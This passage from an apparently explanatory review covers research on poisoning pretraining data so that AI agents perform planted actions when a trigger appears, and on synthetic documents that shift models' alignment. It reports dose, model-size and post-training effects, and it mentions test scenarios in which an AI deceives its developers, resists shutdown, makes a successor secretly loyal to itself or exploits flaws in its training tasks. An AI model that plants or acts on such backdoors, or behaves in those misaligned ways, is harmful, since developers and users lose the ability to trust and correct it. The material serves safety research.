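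The paper claims more broadly that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to insert text while the number of documents needed stays about the same. The attacker must still get those documents into the training data, and developers filter what they collect. Anthropic considers getting access to the data a greater obstacle than the exact number of documents.

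Later evidence supports the caution that 250 documents may not suffice for more complex behaviours or after post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports success rates of 0% after post-training in runs with 250 documents in Chinchilla-optimal corpora, for models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

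## Planted behaviours that must survive agent training

The 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish only had to affect a base model, which was tested during pretraining. An agent, a model that acts by issuing commands to a computer, goes through much more training before anyone uses it. If the planted behaviour is an unwanted action, the model has to keep it through that training and perform it in a format it learns only after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how often this happens at different doses and model sizes.

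### Three model sizes on one corpus

Hu and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. That is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. In the main runs, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. The number and share of poisoned documents were the same for every model, so dilution can't explain differences between model sizes.

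Post-training had three stages, none of which contained poisoned text. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes through about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work. Direct preference optimization then used 9,369 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted 200 command-line tasks, and training reinforced the attempts that a program marked correct.

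The team planted two kinds of trigger, called A and B here, in separate models. After every stage, they tested each model 32 times on each of about 1,000 new prompts containing its trigger. In their main score, a prompt is a success if the planted action appears in any of the 32 attempts. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with the lowest and highest seed results in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model | Final model, single attempt |
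|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% |
| A | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% |
| A | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% |
| B | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| B | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| B | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

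Unpoisoned models of each size that went through the same training never performed the action. Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed it in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training. They also scored about as well as the unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

The final rates rise with model size for both triggers, whereas Graf and colleagues found that larger models retained less of a planted preference after fine-tuning. The evidence is strongest for trigger A between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, where every larger model scored higher than every smaller one. For trigger B, the ranges overlap at every step up in size. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. The larger models might also have learned it better before post-training, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

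Preference training and reinforcement learning changed the rates little. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The post-training here was also fairly light. Because examples were capped at 4,096 tokens, the five passes of fine-tuning used at most about 3 billion tokens in total, while post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion. Longer or more varied post-training might remove more of the behaviour.

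The design of the documents mattered as well as their number. Hu and colleagues repeated the 0.1% runs with a second set of documents, written to a different design. At 4 billion parameters, the final rate for trigger A was 3.2% instead of 92.7%, and for trigger B it was 0.0% instead of 10.5%. An estimate of how many documents are required therefore applies only to the kind of document tested.

### Success in any of 32 attempts

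The any-of-32 score is much higher than the chance that one encounter with the trigger leads to the action. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a prompt succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 28%. At 5% the chance is 81%, and at 10% it is 97%. Researchers call this chance, averaged over all prompts, pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The measure comes from tests of useful abilities, but *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it for undesirable behaviour too.

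Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, across many users, and an attacker needs only one success. It is a sensible way to estimate whether an attack will ever work, but the risk in a single encounter is the single-attempt rate, which is 1.8% rather than 10.5% for trigger B in the largest model.

The two rates also show that successes are spread unevenly across prompts. If every prompt with trigger B had a 1.8% chance per attempt in the largest model, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the action must have appeared in about 17% of attempts on those prompts, on average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. On any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added, but the average of that chance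 over many prompts can shrink much more slowly because some prompts have extremely low success rates. Retrying the same prompt may therefore help an attacker less than the average single-attempt rate suggests.

The apparent effect of model size also depends on the measure. For trigger A, the any-of-32 rate is about 7 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest, while the single-attempt rate is about 73 times as high. Hu and colleagues see no sign that the effect of size is levelling off, but an any-of-32 rate of 92.7% has little room to rise. The single-attempt rate, at 50.9%, would show further growth more clearly.

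The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. In the last stage of Hu and colleagues' training, the two measures moved in the same direction in all six cases, rising slightly for trigger A in the largest model and falling in the other five.

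### An effect that the base model does not show

An experiment that stopped after pretraining would have missed most of the effect. For trigger B, the base models scored 0.4%, 1.1% and 0.4% in order of size, which looks like a negligible effect with no trend. After fine-tuning, the same models scored 3.1%, 6.8% and 13.1%. For trigger A, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model scored lower than the smallest model, but after fine-tuning its rate was about four times as high.

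Base scores also predicted individual models' scores after fine-tuning poorly. The three largest models with trigger A differed only in their random seeds, and as base models they scored 1.3%, about 4% and 85.0%. After fine-tuning, all three scored between 83.8% and 97.7%. Someone testing only the base models would have judged two of them nearly safe.

Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the base models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Fine-tuning taught them to issue commands in that format, and the planted association then affected which commands they issued. On this account, a base model with a low score may still have learned the association from the poisoned documents but been unable to act on it in the test. A test in a format closer to the planted text might have detected more.

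The 1.7-billion-parameter base model with trigger A succeeded on 2.9% of prompts in 32 attempts, whereas the fine-tuned model succeeded in 14.1% of single attempts. Repeated sampling of a base model is therefore not a reliable substitute for post-training it, at least when the test uses an unfamiliar format. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes different results from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, where base models often catch up with trained models if both are allowed many attempts. Those results support the common view that post-training makes the base model's occasional behaviours more frequent.

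Fine-tuning does not always strengthen the behaviour. All three of the smallest models with trigger A scored at least 3.0% before fine-tuning, but one scored only 0.2% afterwards. Other researchers plant documents whose effect later fine-tuning is meant to bring out. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether such effects survive different kinds of post-training.

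### Lower doses in the largest model

To test smaller doses, Hu and colleagues trained two more 4-billion-parameter models with trigger B on the same 100-billion-token corpus. One was trained with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01%) and the other with 2,500 (0.0005%). After all three stages of post-training, the any-of-32 rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The single-attempt rates were 0.04% and 0.07%.

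These results are good evidence that the behaviour can persist at very low doses. The two models never performed the action on the same tasks without the trigger, and the unpoisoned model never performed it with the trigger. The planted documents are therefore the only plausible explanation for the 1.4% rate, which is about 14 of 1,000 prompts.

The results at the two lower doses do not give a usable dose-response curve, because the smaller dose had the larger effect and only one model was trained at each dose. A second set of test prompts gave the same order, with 0.4% for 50,000 documents and 1.7% for 2,500, so the difference between the two models is probably not due to the choice of prompts. It could easily come from the random seeds, though, since the three models trained at the full dose scored 3.8%, about 8% and 20.0%. The order also changed during post-training, as the model with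 50,000 documents had the higher rate after the first two stages, which is what one would expect.

The size of the drop from the full dose is just as uncertain. Hu and colleagues compare the low doses with a single full-dose model, the one that scored 20.0%. Compared with that model, cutting the dose to a tenth reduced the rate 25-fold. Compared with the average of the three full-dose seeds, the reduction is 13-fold, and compared with the lowest-scoring seed, it is less than fivefold.

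Other work suggests that variation of this size is normal. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data came in the same order. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), seeds vary most near the scale at which a capability first appears, where they can split into a group that has the capability and a group that lacks it. Its experiments used 80 versions of a model for each data mixture. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that larger models fall into the successful group more often. The fine-tuning runs of Pallakonda and colleagues split in much the same way near their threshold.

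### The same number of documents at different model sizes

In further runs, Hu and colleagues trained each of the three model sizes on its own Chinchilla-optimal corpus, of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively, and planted fixed numbers of documents. These runs are the closest test so far of whether the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found also holds for a more complex behaviour.

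The zero rates above for 250 documents come from five of these runs, which cover all three sizes for trigger A and the two smaller sizes for trigger B. The table shows the runs with more documents, including the two low-dose runs already described, which also used a Chinchilla-optimal corpus. Each row is a single model, and all rates except those in the last column count a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

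| Documents | Trigger | Parameters | Share | After fine-tuning | Final model | Final model, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | A | 0.6 billion | 0.003% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 2,500 | A | 1.7 billion | 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 2,500 | B | 0.6 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 2,500 | B | 4 billion | 0.0005% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 50,000 | B | 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
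| 50,000 | B | 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 30.1% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 50,000 | B | 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

A few hundred documents were not enough for this behaviour under these conditions. However, these documents were much shorter than those in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens rather than 420,000. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about half a million tokens, are a fairer comparison, and their final rates are still between 0.0% and 1.4%. Both the behaviour and the post-training differ from those in the earlier experiments, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two raised the number of documents needed.

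These results also don't show whether the required number of documents stays constant as models and corpora grow. The zero rates at 250 documents are consistent with a threshold of, say, 100,000 at every size, or with one that rises or falls with size. For trigger A in the largest model, the only doses tested are 250 documents, which had no effect, and about 500,000, which brought the rate to 92.7%. The threshold could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range.

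With 50,000 poisoned documents and trigger B, the final rate rises from 0.6% to 20.8% and then falls to 0.8% as the models and corpora grow, whereas in the main runs it rises steadily with size. Dilution might have outweighed the advantage of size in the largest model, but another result makes the pattern risky to interpret. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that scored 20.8% had a tenth as many poisoned documents as the three models of the same size in the main runs, and they made up a quarter as large a share of its corpus, yet the best of those three models scored only 9.4%. The shorter training run may have helped, since it left less clean text to weaken the association, or this seed may have been unusually susceptible.

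## Synthetic documents about AI behaviour at one percent of pretraining

Poisoned documents usually plant one specific behaviour, but planted text might also change how a model behaves in general. Web corpora contain a great deal of writing about AI systems, from novels about machines that turn on their makers to research papers about models that deceive their developers. A model trained on this writing and later made into an AI assistant might learn to behave the way the writing says AI systems do. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

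In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by planting about 5.5 billion tokens of text about AI behaviour, roughly 13,000 times as much text as the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish. They reason that a model can learn a general claim from its training data and act on it later, even if the prompt doesn't repeat it. They call the resulting tendency an alignment prior, meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when prompted to play a given character.

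### Documents matched to test questions

The test has 4,174 questions. Each addresses the model as an AI, describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, so random guessing would score 50%. Small models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tice and colleagues asked each question in four wordings, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results.

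Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. It wrote 2,671 "article" questions from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, and the other 1,503 from ten chapters of a textbook.

For each article question, other language models wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and 2,780 in which it takes the misaligned one. Each document also explains why the AI rejected the alternative. The roughly 15 million documents total about 11 billion tokens and take the form of research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts, science fiction and plot summaries. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they serve as a held-out set to test whether an effect extends beyond the planted scenarios.

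This procedure starts from the test. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes a more common one, which starts from a single specification, splits it into explicit facts or values, and generates many documents that each support some of them.

Tice and colleagues compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, about 80 tokens per parameter in total. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test format. One model used the ordinary corpus. Two others used the same corpus with added documents, aligned for one model and misaligned for the other, at about 1% of each stage (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining).

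For the fourth model, a keyword filter removed most text about AI. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating other documents.

### A large effect in one direction

The table shows the misalignment rates of the base models.

| Training data | Article questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
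| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Aligned documents lowered the rate by 36 percentage points on the article questions and by 34 on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the right answers to the article questions. Misaligned documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the held-out ones.

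Rates near 50% are hard to interpret because a model that always chose the first option would also score 50% after averaging over both orders. The model trained on the ordinary corpus had the strongest preference for one position, which would have pulled its rate towards 50%. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% could come from this position preference rather than from a more negative picture of AI.

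The filter also removed neutral text, because its most frequent triggers included technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The comparison suggests that ordinary writing about AI raises the misalignment rate, but it can't show that negative portrayals are responsible.

Of the two baselines, the filtered model is closer to a true zero dose, because an ordinary corpus already contains some text about how AI systems behave. Tice and colleagues also added the aligned documents to the filtered corpus, and the rate fell from 31% to 4%. So the planted documents have a large effect whether or not the corpus contains other writing about AI.

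### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two passes) followed by direct preference optimization on 270,000 pairs of answers. They were then tested on the article questions with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to be helpful, honest and harmless. The misalignment rate was 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained on aligned documents. Without a system prompt, the rates were 35% and 13%.

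The difference also lasted through a further round of fine-tuning on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models roughly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training.

The model trained on misaligned documents ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, with a misalignment rate of 27% without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have proposed for toxic text. But the model's rate had already dropped sharply in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, while misaligned documents still made up the same share of the training data, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that drop.

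Adding aligned documents lowered the average score on seven standard capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The largest drop, from 49% to 45%, occurred when the documents were included throughout training. In that model, accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%. Accuracy fell to 54% with misaligned documents but stayed at 66% when the aligned documents were added to the filtered corpus, so it is doubtful that descriptions of well-behaved AI caused the loss. Tice and colleagues mention reshuffling the data as a possible cause, but could not afford repeated runs to measure how much the scores normally vary.

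### One share and three timings

The main comparison tests only two doses, zero and about 1%. The effect might rise steadily between them, or it might reach its full size at a hundredth of the higher dose and then level off.

Tice and colleagues also trained models with less planted text, but they changed when it appeared as well. One pair of models trained on the documents only during midtraining. Another pair trained on them only in an extra stage of a billion tokens at the end, which was half planted documents and half repeated midtraining text. The table gives the rates on the article questions, measured after post-training with no system prompt.

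| Planted documents | Where they appear | Planted tokens | Share of that stage | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned | Midtraining | 500 million | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned | Final stage | 500 million | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
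| Misaligned | Midtraining | 500 million | 1% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned | Final stage | 500 million | 50% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, the documents planted later had a larger effect in both directions, although they contained one eleventh as much text. The later misaligned documents pushed the rate well above 50%, which neither guessing nor a position preference could do. They also raised it to 60% and 68% on the held-out questions. Because amount, density and position all change from row to row, a plot of these rates against planted tokens would misleadingly suggest that a larger dose weakens the effect.

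The models with documents throughout and those with documents only in midtraining used the same planted text in midtraining, so they differ mainly in the 5 billion tokens planted earlier. In the base models, this earlier text weakened the effect of both kinds of document. With aligned documents, the misalignment rate was slightly higher with the earlier text than without it (9.2% against 6.0%), and with misaligned documents it was much lower (50.8% against 67.2%). After post-training, the effect of the earlier aligned text reversed, and the misalignment rate was much lower with it (13.2%) than without it (24.2%).

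The midtraining and final-stage models trained on the same amount of planted text, but midtraining spread it over about 12,000 updates and the final stage packed it into about 240. In the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, packing examples into fewer updates made each example less effective, so density alone probably doesn't explain the final stage's stronger result. The final stage had two other advantages. No long stretch of other text followed it before the base model was tested, and its learning rate started again from a high value. The Hubble models likewise memorized late insertions better than early ones.

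Post-training reduced the effect more in models that saw the aligned documents only late in training. The model with documents throughout kept 61% of its advantage over the ordinary model, the final-stage model 45% and the midtraining model 28%. Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining alone gives most of the benefit, but after post-training this depends on the prompt. The midtraining model had about half the benefit of the model with documents throughout when there was no system prompt, and about four fifths when the system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

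The rates usually settled near their final level early in midtraining. By the first checkpoint, after 2,000 updates, a model had trained on only about 84 million planted midtraining tokens, and Tice and colleagues infer that far less text might have been enough. However, the models were also learning the multiple-choice format during this stage, which could have changed their rates too. Finding where the effect levels off requires training separate models at smaller doses, as later midtraining experiments have done.

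A large number of tokens does not guarantee a large effect. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction in midtraining, using the filtered corpus. One was 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, and the other was 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character named by a special token. Both worked much less well than the 500 million tokens of documents matched to the questions. Much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, and little of it puts the AI in situations like those in the test. The first collection also contained only 5,219 long texts, whereas the 500 million tokens of matched documents contained roughly 680,000 texts, or about 250 for each article question if they were evenly spread.

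*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents about compassionate AI with question-and-answer pairs of similar content to find out which generalises better. The model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens, but the model trained on pairs learned from only about 0.19 million, because only the answers counted in its training. An advantage for documents could therefore come from their format or from having about 27 times as much text.

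A dose of 1% need not be a serious obstacle for a developer, unlike for an attacker. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly a billion synthetic tokens. At that price, 1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would cost about $50,000, although it might be hard to keep that much text varied. Tice and colleagues leave open whether larger models would need a fixed amount of synthetic text or a fixed share of the corpus.

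### Objections to the measurements

A model that picks the aligned option in a two-option question may still act differently when it has a real task and tools. Tice and colleagues accept this. Their models are too weak for long tasks, and they chose to use their compute on many small models instead of a few capable ones. They checked the questions with GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when a system prompt asked for harmless behaviour and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. This confirms that the options are clearly labelled, but not that a model's choice predicts its actions. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a near-total shift in preference for a false answer caused a much smaller shift in decisions.

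Each condition also has only one training run, so the published error bars cover variation between the eight versions of the prompt but not between runs. Tice and colleagues cite the cost, about $35,000 per model, and earlier work that found training surprisingly stable across random seeds. Hu and colleagues, however, saw large differences between seeds for a rare backdoor. Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the main result, because all six base models trained with aligned documents (three timings, each with and without the filter) had rates below 10%. Some of these models share a pretraining run, so they aren't six independent trials. The 6-point rise from misaligned documents throughout training isn't supported by similar results across several models and could be noise.

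With thousands of documents written for each question, the training comes close to teaching the test. The fall from 40% to 6% on held-out questions is strong evidence that the effect isn't confined to the planted scenarios. Still, the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both deal with the worries of AI safety researchers. Tice and colleagues say the matched documents may have done better than the fiction mainly because they were similar to the test. On a personality test, the aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed broad traits such as openness, and post-training removed most of the difference.

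A fourth objection is that the safety examples in the post-training data mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the test is about deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues grant that this mismatch complicates the comparison with post-training, and they give it as the reason aligned models became slightly more misaligned during that stage. They maintain that the core finding still holds because every model had the same post-training.

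The scores of other finished models make the practical benefit less certain. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models of similar size, had misalignment rates of 17% and 15% on the article questions without a system prompt, close to the 13% for the model trained with aligned documents throughout. Both did much better on the capability tests. Stronger ordinary training may therefore achieve much of the same improvement, and the experiment does not show how much planted documents would add to such training.

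The planted documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix was consistently better than the others.

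*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a 70-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training. The planted text was about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, arguing that an aligned model may exploit flaws in its training tasks because this helps developers find and fix them. The documents were meant to keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways if training later rewarded such exploits, but they did not.

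### Reflections inserted into web pages

A second pretraining experiment separates timing from amount more cleanly. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into existing documents instead of adding new documents. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and privacy, and a language model used it to write reflections on web pages, each reflection about 53 tokens long. Post-training later gave the assistant the same kind of voice. During pretraining, the model being trained predicted the text after a reflection as if the reflection were absent, so it learned the same thing from the rest of each page as it would have without the reflection.

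The reflections went into 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. Half of the annotated text came from pages that a classifier had rated harmful, and half came from a random sample of the rest. Measured in tokens, the dose was 2.7 billion, or 0.55% of the 500-billion-token corpus. The document figures count whole pages, and most of the text on those pages has nothing to do with the planted values.

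Minder and colleagues trained four models of 3 billion parameters: one with no reflections, one with reflections throughout, one with the same reflections only in midtraining, and one with both, which trained on each reflection twice. They did not vary the share of reflections in steps, so this experiment doesn't give a dose-response curve either. But the second and third models trained on exactly the same reflections, unlike the models in Tice and colleagues' timing comparison. The one remaining difference besides timing is that the midtraining version took nearly three times as many updates as the stage it replaced, because each sequence held only one document.

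After identical post-training, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model on dilemmas that neither the reflections nor the post-training targeted. It also followed the constitution more closely. The midtraining model did no better on the dilemmas than the model without reflections, but midtraining was enough for jailbreak resistance. A second pass through the reflections improved jailbreak resistance but brought no comparable gain on the constitution or the dilemmas.

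Almost none of this was visible in the base models. On four-option questions about the constitution, the model with reflections throughout scored 52.1% before post-training and the unmodified model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. After post-training, they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. The gap on the dilemmas grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points. Tice and colleagues instead saw large differences that shrank in post-training.

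The post-training data probably explains much of this contrast. Minder and colleagues rewrote the answers in their fine-tuning data in the voice of the reflections. With the original answers, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with reflections throughout still cited the missing article 21% as often as usual, averaged over five articles, and the unmodified model never did. The planted text had an effect that appeared only after suitable post-training, much as the backdoors of Hu and colleagues appeared after fine-tuning.

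The closest test of a lower dose used smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Restricting the reflections to harmful pages, or to harmless ones, removed about half of the annotated text and weakened both constitution-following and resistance to jailbreaks. Each restriction also narrowed the range of annotated pages, so the decline could come from less text or less variety. Wording also mattered. With a full dose of third-person reflections, or of plain page summaries, the model followed the constitution about as well as one with no reflections.

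Minder and colleagues report that the advantage of starting early grows with scale. On the dilemmas, it rose from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger. The larger model had nearly twice the parameters, five times the training text and five times as many annotated documents (51.4 million against 10 million), so the annotated share of the text was roughly constant. Any of these three differences could have produced the increase. Each scale had only one run per condition, and the published confidence intervals don't include variation between seeds.

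## Midtraining doses from one million to one billion tokens

Midtraining is short enough that researchers can train a separate model at every dose, which Tice and colleagues did not do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Sid Baines, Jonathan Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) covers doses from 1 million to 1 billion tokens in models of 4 billion to 110 billion parameters. Its synthetic documents describe what AI systems try to achieve in an invented job, and its tests check whether a model trained on them makes decisions the same way.

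### A task that two motivations can explain

In the invented job, AI clerks assign trading voyages to ship crews. Each prompt lists one or more voyages and the crews bidding for them, and the model names a crew for each voyage. Baines and colleagues made up the world and its rules so that models would have few associations with them from pretraining.

A clerk can be motivated either to follow a charter or to maximize profit. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill for the voyage, fewer than three voyages that week, and any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three further rules break ties. The charter ignores cost. The most profitable crew is the one with the lowest total quote, because the payment for a voyage is fixed.

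Some models were trained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, others on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and control models on neither. All were then trained on 100 million tokens of ordinary assistant conversations and on 8,192 examples of the task. In the basic version of the experiment, following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice of crew in every example. The examples teach the task without showing the motivation behind the choice, so the documents should determine which motivation the model adopts.

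The test uses voyages on which the two rules pick different crews. On average, the charter's choice costs about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew. Each model makes 3,000 decisions in prompt formats absent from its training.

### What a dose contains

The doses count every pass through the text. Each model trained on its documents four times, so a dose of 190 million tokens is four passes through 47.5 million tokens, or about 47,600 charter documents. The largest dose, 1 billion tokens, is four passes through about 180,000 documents.

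Baines and colleagues mixed the documents one to one with ordinary text from the midtraining data of Olmo 3. The control models trained on the same total number of tokens, but only on ordinary text from this source. At a dose of 190 million tokens, for example, a charter model and its control each trained on 380 million tokens.

Target documents make up half of the midtraining data at every dose, so a larger dose means a longer midtraining stage. If the effect grows with the dose, a rising share of target documents can't be the reason, but the larger number of updates could be. At about 262,000 tokens per update, the 1-million-token dose takes only about 8 updates and the 190-million-token dose about 1,450. A weak result at the lowest dose could reflect too few updates as well as too little text.

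Each smaller set of documents is the first part of the next larger one, and even the smallest covers every rule. A larger dose therefore adds more documents about the same rules.

### The dose curves

The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew after training only on ambiguous examples. GLM-4.5-Air has 110 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token.

| Model | Document tokens | Charter documents | Control | Profit documents |
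|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 50 million | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 1 million | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 5 million | 39% | 29% | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 19 million | 49% | 18% | 20% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50 million | 65% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 5 million | 48% | 40% | 34% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 19 million | 46% | 32% | 30% |
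| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 50 million | 62% | 26% | 23% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 12% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million | 84% | 53% | 18% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | – | – |

Each figure comes from a single training run. The four 27-billion-parameter controls trained on no charter documents, yet their rates range from 26% to 43% in no clear order. A 10-point gap between a charter model and its control is therefore weak evidence that the documents had an effect.

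In the 12-billion-parameter model, 1 million tokens of charter documents had no visible effect. The charter rate exceeded the control's by 10 points at 5 million tokens and by 31 points at 19 million, and it kept rising up to the highest dose tested. Between 1 million and 50 million tokens, it rose by an average of about 28 points for each tenfold increase in dose. This is roughly log-linear, although four doses are too few to rule out other shapes.

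The rate in the 27-billion-parameter model was also highest at its largest dose. Only GLM-4.5-Air plateaued, with 90% at 190 million tokens and 89% at 1 billion. The same model reached 98% to 99% when all its task examples followed the charter, so the task doesn't limit the rate to about 90%.

These results give little evidence that larger models need a smaller dose. The 27-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the 12-billion-parameter model at 19 million and 50 million tokens, and its lead over its own control was smaller. GLM-4.5-Air scored much higher at 20 million tokens, but so did its control, and the gap between them was 31 points, the same as for the 12-billion-parameter model at 19 million. GLM-4.5-Air also belongs to a different model family, and its run at 20 million tokens used an earlier version of the training recipe.

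The 4-billion-parameter model shows the size effect most clearly. Its charter rate after ambiguous examples stayed at 11% or 12% at doses of 1, 5 and 50 million tokens. Training on charter examples alone brought the rate to about 95%, so the model could learn the charter's choices. When 2% of the task examples favoured the charter, the model trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents chose the charter's crew 26% of the time, against 11% for its control. This suggests that midtraining did influence the model, although Baines and colleagues conclude that it never did.

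### An opposing dose of 164 examples

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with examples that favour one motivation over the other. The table shows the results for GLM-4.5-Air after 190 million tokens of midtraining documents. Each cell gives the rate of charter choices, then the rate of profit choices. The rest are other crews and unreadable answers, which made up 38% of the answers in one case.

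| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
| None (control) | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |

With 164 profit examples, the charter model's rate of charter choices fell from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above the control. Increasing the dose of charter documents to 1 billion tokens raised the rate with the same examples only to 17%. In the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the rate was between 5% and 9% at every dose, about the same as in their controls.

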